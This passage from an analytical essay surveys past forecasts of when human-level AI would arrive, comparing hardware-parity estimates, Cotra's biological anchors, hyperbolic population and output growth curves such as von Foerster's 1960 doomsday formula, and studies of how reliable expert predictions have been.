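Two rows use the same estimate of the brain, 10¹⁴, but their dates are more than twenty years apart because they assume machines at different prices. The supercomputers that Bostrom described cost around $90 million. Bringing that down to $1,000 takes more than 16 doublings of computing power per dollar, or about 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. Over three decades Moravec raised his estimate of the brain a hundredfold, while the price of the machine he had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000. The supercomputer is the better guide to when the first human-level AI will arrive, because whoever builds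 it will probably be willing to spend a great deal. The price of a personal computer matters more for how quickly such systems spread.

Bostrom's dates start from the fastest computer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. That was six doublings short of Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, and about 17 short of Bostrom's own unrounded estimate. He tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months, which produced the ranges in the table. He then allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines, and guessed that neuroscience would supply the principles for the software by about 2012. Together, these assumptions give dates from about 2012 to 2034, which is roughly how he arrived at the first third of the century.

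Kurzweil based his date for the Singularity on much more computing power than that of one brain. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning, he put the combined power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations a second and expected the world to manufacture that much computing power every year by the early 2030s. He thought the change would not yet be profound enough then, so he placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected annual production to be a billion times as large. AI Impacts saw no reason why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. A factor of a million would have made his date seven or eight years earlier, about 2037, which is inside the 2020 to 2040 window.

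Kurzweil's date also requires the doublings to speed up. According to the appendix, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023 and 10²⁶ around 2049, which means 33 doublings in 26 years, or one about every nine months. If power doubled only every two years, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until about 2089. Kurzweil had some evidence for acceleration. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He explained this with a model in which knowledge improves computers, computers add to knowledge, and the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. The resulting curve keeps getting steeper but never reaches infinity on a particular date, so 2045 is a threshold he chose, not a point where his equation breaks down.

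The 1992 workshop that Vinge described, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, shows how much the first step matters. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain, meaning a factor of a thousand. Another minority, who suspected that single neurons are powerful computers themselves, put the gap at as much as ten orders. With a fixed doubling time, the dates are:

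| Shortfall in 1992 | Power doubles every 18 months | Power doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 2007 | 2012 |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 2042 | 2058 |

Even if everyone had agreed on the doubling time, the predicted dates would have ranged over at least 35 years, while the 2020 to 2040 window is only 20 years wide. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the majority's range of ten to forty years corresponds to a shortfall in computing power of two to eight orders of magnitude.

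Vinge thought that if the pessimists were right, engineers would not be able to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and hardware progress would begin to level off soon after 2000. He therefore did not expect hardware parity in 2042 or 2058 under their assumptions, and his range of 2005 to 2030 excludes this ten-order case.

### What the hardware did

Supercomputers passed most of the estimates on time. The fastest machine already exceeded 10¹² in 1997, and several had passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that level for about six million dollars by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, which exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain and fell within Bostrom's range of dates. On the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011 and the American Summit passed 10¹⁷ in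 2018, again within Bostrom's range. From 1997 to 2018 the power of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months.

Cheap computers did less well by Kurzweil's standard. In a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020, and in his appendix he gave the date as 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit calculations a second. That is already close to Moravec's target for about 2030, but less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

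Whether Moore's law survived depends on how it is measured. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. The transistor counts that Thorstad cites doubled 25 times between 1972 and 2022, or once every two years, but the speed of a single processor has risen much more slowly since the mid-2000s. Bostrom saw in 2000 that the measures might diverge, because Blue Gene would get its power from huge numbers of processors rather than much faster ones. He proposed tracking how much computing power $100 million would buy. He also thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so for transistor counts it did better than he expected.

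For AI, growing budgets mattered more than any version of Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reported in 2022 that the computing power used in AI had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010. A doubling every two years would have multiplied it by only 64. Most of the increase came from developers buying far more chips, running them for longer and using chips better suited to the work. Even a forecaster in 1998 who knew the exact future price of computing would have missed this increase, because it depended on how much money companies would risk.

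The parity dates have held up fairly well as forecasts of hardware, but the early ones failed as forecasts of AI. The best machines passed Moravec's figure in 2005. Bostrom allowed another decade for researchers to get access to such machines, and it ended in 2015 without human-level AI. Either Moravec's estimate was too low or the software took longer than ten years, and it's impossible to tell which from the hardware record.

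### Hardware without software

Critics had long argued that speed alone does not make a computer intelligent, and Bostrom agreed in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his 2003 reply to critics. He had used processing power only to estimate the hardware needed to copy human thought, and he accepted that the software was the harder problem. One of his critics, Jerry Ravetz, argued that anyone familiar with the failures of large computer systems would stop fantasising about ever smarter machines.

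Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's suggestion that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, is a version of the same worry. If it were true, nothing special would happen when hardware matched the computing power of the brain. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 looking back at the Y2K problem, the fear that old programs would fail at the turn of the millennium, as the first famous example in a long series of software disasters.

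Bostrom replied that the objection applies mainly to handwritten programs, which stop working when one part goes wrong. Brains work despite their unreliable parts, so programs modelled on them might also tolerate errors. In his 1998 paper he had argued that such programs would need fairly little information from neuroscience, because much of the cortex organises itself through experience. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. If a few learning rules can produce vision in tissue that normally handles sound, engineers may need to discover only those rules and a suitable starting structure.

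Bostrom was partly right, but he wrongly doubted that backpropagation, a method that adjusts the connections in an artificial network to reduce its errors, would work well for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Backpropagation now trains the largest AI models. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. More computing power had already made harder tasks possible in robotics. According to Moravec's 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a million instructions a second were enough for a vision program to track a white line, ten million to follow complex grey patches, and a hundred million to follow a road.

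Hardware helped to produce software, because with enough computing power people could let a network learn what they didn't know how to program. AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, appeared in 2012, within the ten or fifteen years that Vinge had allowed for the turn to biological methods. Researchers later measured progress in efficiency against it. The success of such networks is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that computing power does nothing for the software problem, but forecasters can't infer from it how much computing power is enough.

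The success of learning also exposes a mistake in the parity calculation, which includes the computation needed to run a mind but leaves out the computation needed to train one. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Blue Gene/L, which in 2005 was more powerful than a brain by Moravec's estimate, would have had to run continuously for about 12 years to do that many. Nobody in 2005 could have trained GPT-3 in a reasonable time, even if they had known exactly how to build it.

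### From running a brain to training one

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method is known as biological anchors because it bases each estimate of the training cost on something in biology. She announced the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that her numbers were still very much in flux.

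The simplest anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs as a person grows up. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so a brain running at Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second would have performed 10²³ operations by then, about as many as it took to train GPT-3. Since GPT-3 was far below human level, either the brain performs many more operations than Moravec thought or it learns far more efficiently than GPT-3 did. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, at 10²⁸ operations, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones.

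Three other anchors suppose that the finished system runs at about the speed of a brain, and differ in their horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. Someone can judge a change in how a program completes sentences within seconds, but may need months to judge a change in how it manages a company. The genome anchor gives the network as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Epoch AI lists the medians and the weight that Cotra gave each anchor:

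| Anchor | Operations needed, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra's medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so she was far more open about her uncertainty than the parity forecasters had been. To turn her estimates into dates, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that every two or three years better methods would halve the computation needed, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output. She arrived at a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and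 a 50 per cent chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward by ten years, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She changed her estimate because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and because she thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. Only the second reason was a direct observation of events. The first changed what she was predicting, and the third changed the probability she gave to one of her assumptions about training.

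In the discussion below *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader asked whether Cotra still believed that algorithmic efficiency, the amount a system can achieve with a given amount of computation, doubles only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. Other readers raised a problem that would instead make her estimated dates later. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network grows more slowly than the network itself, so a network a thousand times larger would need about 250 times as much data. New research had found that it should get a thousand times as much.

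### Why Cotra's date now looks late

Algorithmic efficiency turned out to be the important question. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute combines raw computing power with algorithmic efficiency. In the data from 2020 to 2025, raw computing power alone grew that fast and algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

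Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, is about 300 billion times GPT-3's 10²³. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that anchor in 2041, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to anchors that required more computation. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

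Cotra admitted that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that between 2012 and 2019 researchers cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought the result was inflated by the many researchers optimising for that one narrow test. Alexander reports that later research found the AlexNet result had instead understated progress, since matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while efficiency at the frontier was rising much faster. The measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so the threefold figure is also uncertain and may not last.

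Correcting the growth rate also can't show that the anchors are right, and *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that they never were. Its main example is the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for more than 90 per cent of the computation, although what individual worms compute seems to have no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the result. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast averages the Second Coming with an alien landing. If the extremes do cancel, the date depends almost entirely on the middle anchor, and therefore on a guess about horizon length.

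The same reply argues that training computation is a worse measure of progress than it used to be. Since about 2024, developers have also improved their systems by letting them compute for longer before answering. According to the reply, GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that long computations soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace larger training runs for most purposes. That comparison depends on prices, which have changed quickly.

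*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method more modestly, as a way to set limits on the date, though Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Training one enormous network is a brute-force approach, and a cleverer method might succeed sooner, so the year when someone could afford the training is a rough latest date. This is a reasonable use of the calculation, but Cotra also published probabilities, and Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the field's current median estimate.

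Some recent forecasters have kept her approach to computing power but no longer base it on the brain. According to AI Impacts' summary, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that 10²⁹ operations would probably be enough for transformative AI and that someone would probably use that many by 2040. His group, AI Futures, has since based the threshold on the performance of AI systems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model set the effective compute needed for an automated coder using the research group METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Forecasters using this method don't need to know how many operations a neuron performs, but they do have to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete to reach the threshold. Alexander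 reports that the group's guess for serious self-improvement is between a few weeks and a few months.

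## Can long-run growth curves give a date?

A forecaster can also ignore computers and extend a much longer trend. World population and world output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, and if that growth was hyperbolic, the curve that fits it reaches infinity in a particular year. In 1993, Eder used population this way to argue for a Singularity in 2035. The best-known date of this kind was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

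### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They supposed that because people can talk to one another and cooperate, a larger human population would cope better with nature and its growth rate would rise with its size. In other animals, such as fruit flies in a crowded milk bottle, competition for food slows growth.

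They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and *N* goes to infinity. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly every time half of the remaining years have gone by. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

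The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The year was a real result of the fit, with a margin of five and a half years either way, and anyone can compare the formula with what happened. The first three population figures below come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

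| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For three decades, world population was ahead of von Foerster's formula. A list of follow-ups kept by the systems scientist Umpleby includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987, both in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom UA.News cites in *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the formula predicted population better than most demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks population fell behind it from around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still slightly ahead in 1994, but the gap was so small by then that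 the two could disagree simply because they used different population estimates.

The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. In the formula, the rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7 per cent in 1970, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1 per cent around 1970 and then fell. By 1980 at the latest, population was growing too slowly to stay on the curve, but the total remained ahead for more than a decade because it was already above the curve. Umpleby's 1987 title was accurate, but the acceleration the forecast depended on had already ended.

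Von Foerster's projection reaches infinity because it assumes that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Several news reports about the date, including UA.News and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), wrongly say that he assumed exponential growth. If the 3 billion people of 1960 had kept multiplying at the peak rate of 2.1 per cent a year, there would be about 12 billion in 2026.

### Why the fit failed

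People stopped turning extra resources into extra children. As Origo explains, the population boomed because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because parents had more babies. Once most children survived, families had fewer of them, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Demographers call this the demographic transition. The world's birth rate is now just under half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

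Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that halving the birth rate would hold the population steady. They thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. Birth rates have since halved in most of the world without such a mechanism.

The formula has held up better as a description of the past. Yakovenko plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero in the year the population would become infinite. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) similarly finds that the 1960 formula best describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that the pattern has reversed over the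 last six decades.

Population data from earlier centuries give a much later date, however. The 1960 article claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. But when Yakovenko fitted a similar curve to the data from 10,000 BC to 1700, it reached infinity in 3130. On his figures, an Elizabethan with perfect data would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels, and nobody could have predicted either from the earlier population figures.

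Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data contain no decline to fit, so the fall comes from his choice of a formula that is nearly symmetrical around the peak. His peak comes more than fifty years before the one the United Nations projects, so his forecast can soon be tested.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation holds only while the population is small compared with a certain scale, and it breaks down as the curve nears the date it predicts. The formula is therefore least reliable for that date, its most striking result. Vinge had similarly described a singularity as a place where a simple model fails.

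### From people to output

After population growth slowed, researchers looked for better explanations of the long acceleration and for other quantities that might still be accelerating. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined population estimates going back a million years with a theory of technology. More people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so a larger population improves its technology faster and can then feed more people. Kremer's model allowed for the recent slowdown, so it explains the acceleration without predicting a date when population would become infinite.

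The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues extended the analysis to economic output. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output from AD 1 to 1973 followed a quadratic hyperbola. It grew in proportion to 1/(*t*₀ − *t*)², where *t*₀ is the year in which the formula gives infinite output. Output rose more steeply than population because production per person was increasing too. Korotayev put *t*₀ for output at about 2005, but the world economy stopped following this curve in the 1970s. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The time fell from 1,000 years for the doubling that ended in AD 1000 to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

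Johansen and Sornette, two physicists, fitted curves to population, world output and stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index that went back to 1790. They concluded that all of these pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They got this narrow range by adding oscillations that become faster as the date approaches. Without the oscillations, their fit to population gave 2078 and their fit to the Dow gave 2068. They estimated the ten-year margin by refitting the population curve with data points removed, but excluded the one refit that disagreed badly, which used data only up to 1970.

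Johansen and Sornette also used their equation to predict that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, so it would then have had to rise by 150 per cent in about two and a half years to reach 100,000. They had warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

They did not expect anything to become infinite. A spinning coin speeds up as it settles, and the ideal equations give it infinitely many turns, but friction stops it first. They argued that growth would also be cut short, and that the slowdown in population growth since 1970 could be a sign that humanity had already begun the transition to a new regime. The roughly eighty years between 1970 and 2052 are only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. This is a reasonable way to think about history, but it makes the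 forecast hard to test, because either acceleration or a slowdown before 2052 would support it.

### Growth in jumps

Hanson (1998) doubted that a single smooth curve described long-run growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he used estimates of world output that began two million years ago. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by an average of 10 per cent, while a series of exponential curves missed by less than 2 per cent. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

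If another transition followed the same pattern, the new economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson estimated the timing by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes had. One version of his model gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used, and only 2032 falls between 2020 and 2040. His preferred version gave 1976 and 1996, both in the past when he revised the paper in 2000.

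These dates rest on only two or three transitions in human history, so small changes to the model affect them greatly. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a transition within about 50 years to an economy that doubled every one month to four years. By 2000 he was writing of a transition within the next century and a doubling time of weeks. In his preferred model, the industrial mode would begin to outweigh the older part of the economy only around 2020, halfway through a long, slow transition in which growth would rise towards 12 per cent a year. Instead, the world economy has taken longer to double since 1975.

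Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a debate over whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. If it followed a smooth hyperbola, the curve implies a date, the point at which it goes to infinity. But if growth came in a few jumps, a long period of steady growth is normal, and the data from that period contain almost no information about when it will end.

### Twelve thousand years of output

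The most careful attempt to get a date from economic history is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people each produced some $400 a year, to 2019, when output was about $74 trillion. To allow for wars, plagues and lucky inventions, he fitted a growth curve with random shocks and simulated thousands of possible histories. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

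In nearly all the histories simulated with David Roodman's model of economic growth, the economy eventually exploded, but the timing varied widely. It exploded by 3000 BC in one history and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. For histories that start in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range from 2031 to 2063. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 per cent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

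The 32-year range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers random events and imprecise estimates of the model's parameters but not, as Roodman notes, the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. He found signs that the structure is wrong when he fitted the model only to data before a given year and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. A version of the curve without shocks reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which requires average growth of 11 per cent a year from 2019, compared with under 4 per cent between 2000 and 2019.

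The data are also very uncertain, because for most of the period economists derive output from rough guesses about population size. A commenter who appears to be Roodman wrote in response to *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that with such bad data, advanced mathematics may offer little more insight than verbal debate. He added that if a researcher declares a curve true and calls every departure from it an error, any curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline.

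### Plotting the milestones of history

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used events instead of quantities. He took 15 lists of milestones, such as the origin of life, the first tools, writing and the computer. For each milestone, he plotted the time until the next one against how long ago it happened. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line, so the gaps had shrunk in proportion to their distance from the present. He took this as evidence of acceleration, but he based his date of 2045 on computing power.

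The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found a similar pattern in the turning points of evolution and history. In his series each interval is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If one interval lasts 1,000 years, all the later ones together take only about 600. Panov's series ended around 2004. In 2018 Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both sets of milestones and got 2029 for Kurzweil's and 2027 for Panov's, though he expected change to slow after that point.

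Both dates fall inside the 2020 to 2040 window, but Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled one of the lists Kurzweil used, objected that the person who draws such a curve also chooses the milestones. No rule determines whether the printing press and the steam engine each count as one milestone, or whether the internet counts as one or five. People also know more about recent events. Suppose a historian lists ten important events from the last ten years, ten more from the last hundred and ten more from the last thousand. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present even if the pace of change has been constant. A list made the same way in 1800 would have pointed to a date around 1800.

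Modis also argued that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, as knowledge does in Sandberg's Inflexion Point. An S-curve that has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling is only about 10 per cent below the exponential curve it started on. Von Foerster's formula typically missed the population estimates by 7 per cent, so data of that quality would barely show a ceiling ten times the present level. When Modis fitted an S-curve to his own milestones, he concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak.

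Chislenko argued that extending a trend without analysing its causes is only a mental exercise. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A five-year-old who is 1.1 metres tall would reach that height at about 16. Chislenko also complained in 1998 that enthusiasts always plot whatever is about to peak, and the curves in this literature fit that complaint well. Population was the natural choice in 1960, and several researchers turned to output after population growth had slowed.

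| Curve | Data | Fitted form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population, AD 0 to 1958 | Hyperbola | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| Kremer, 1993 | World population, from one million BC | Growth driven by ideas, with a slowdown | None |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output, from two million BC | Series of exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 in one version |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and share prices | Accelerating curve with oscillations | 2042 to 2062 |
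| Korotayev | World output, AD 1 to 1973 | Quadratic hyperbola | About 2005 |
| Panov | Turning points in evolution and history | Shrinking intervals | About 2004 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Kurzweil's and Panov's milestones | Hyperbola | 2029 and 2027 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | Hyperbolic growth with random shocks | 2031 to 2063, median 2047 |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | World population, 1700 to 2023 | Hyperbola that turns into a peak | 2030 |

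About half of the rows have a date inside the window, but the fits don't determine the date precisely enough for this to mean much. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year when the curve reaches infinity, and each gave a tolerable fit to the population data up to 1998. Yakovenko argues that later data favour 2030, but the same data show population departing from the hyperbola.

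### Could AI restart the acceleration?

In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for more direct signs that computers were pushing the economy towards a singularity. Whether they can do so depends on how easily they can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they replace them easily, businesses will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it becomes cheaper, capital owners will receive a growing share of income, and productivity will rise faster and faster. If they don't, the work that computers can't do will limit overall growth. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. But his data predate the current generation of AI models, so they can't show whether those models have changed the trend.

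More recent evidence on productivity is even less favourable to a smooth acceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by a roughly constant amount, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first, but only by 1 per cent once it reaches 200. Constant gains correspond to *p* = 0 in the earlier equation for a self-improving machine, while an explosion needs *p* above 1.

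Defenders of the long-run curves reply that such data come from a period when the feedback loop was broken. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The demographic transition removed the first step, because richer families stopped having more children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this to explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years but income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers, restoring the loop. Scott Alexander also made this case in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) recorded.

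Roodman gives an example of how strong the full loop could be. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output rises to four. Investment is then four times as large, so each input triples in the next generation and output reaches 36. With fixed technology, output would have gone from one to two to four. The example assumes that ideas don't become harder to find. But Roodman found that an explosion is possible even if they do, as long as the resources for finding them grow fast enough.

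The reply is a good reason not to treat 150 years of steady growth as proof that growth can never accelerate again. It works only if AI can replace nearly all of the people in the loop, because Thorstad's point that one slow step in ten limits the whole process applies to an economy too. Roodman thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion, but his data contain no period in which machines did the research. Two forecasters can therefore accept the same twelve thousand years of figures and date the explosion 45 years apart, if one expects machines to do the research in 2035 and the other in 2080.

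## How reliable have dated forecasts and expert surveys been?

Forecasts based on hardware estimates or growth curves still rely on human judgement for the last step. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions, made by 2018, of when human-level AI would arrive. Many cannot be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. Researchers have therefore mostly studied whether experts agree with one another, whether they differ from other people, and whether their dates depend on something unrelated to AI, such as the forecaster's age.

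### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), drew on 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. For a forecast that named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a source that collected several opinions, he used the median expert's. Some people had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, and he left those dates unchanged because the list contained about as many of each. Under these rules, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, a year Vinge never named. A phrase like "within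 thirty years" is harder to convert, because it gives a date 15 years earlier if read as a range starting now than if read as a deadline.

Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were later than 2100. But the predictions peaked at 16 to 25 years after the date of writing, a range that contained 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39 per cent). One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

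Some of the forecasts behind the 2020 to 2040 window fit this pattern. When the forecasts were made, Legg's average date was 19 years away, Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was 24 years away, and Sutton's even-odds date was 25 years away. Eder's and Waltz's dates don't fit, because they were 42 and 49 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor forecasts because psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and get quick feedback. A researcher who dates human-level AI is predicting a unique event and may get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which takes steady work, from insight, which takes new ideas. A manager can estimate fairly well when a team will finish a video game, even though the work is creative, because teams have finished many games before. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will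 prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they at least know exactly what they have to prove. A forecaster who expects human-level AI as soon as computers are fast enough is treating the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that such forecasters often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

### A misread column

One of the main findings of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for how each person reached their prediction. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and other people who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an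 argument were counted as non-experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

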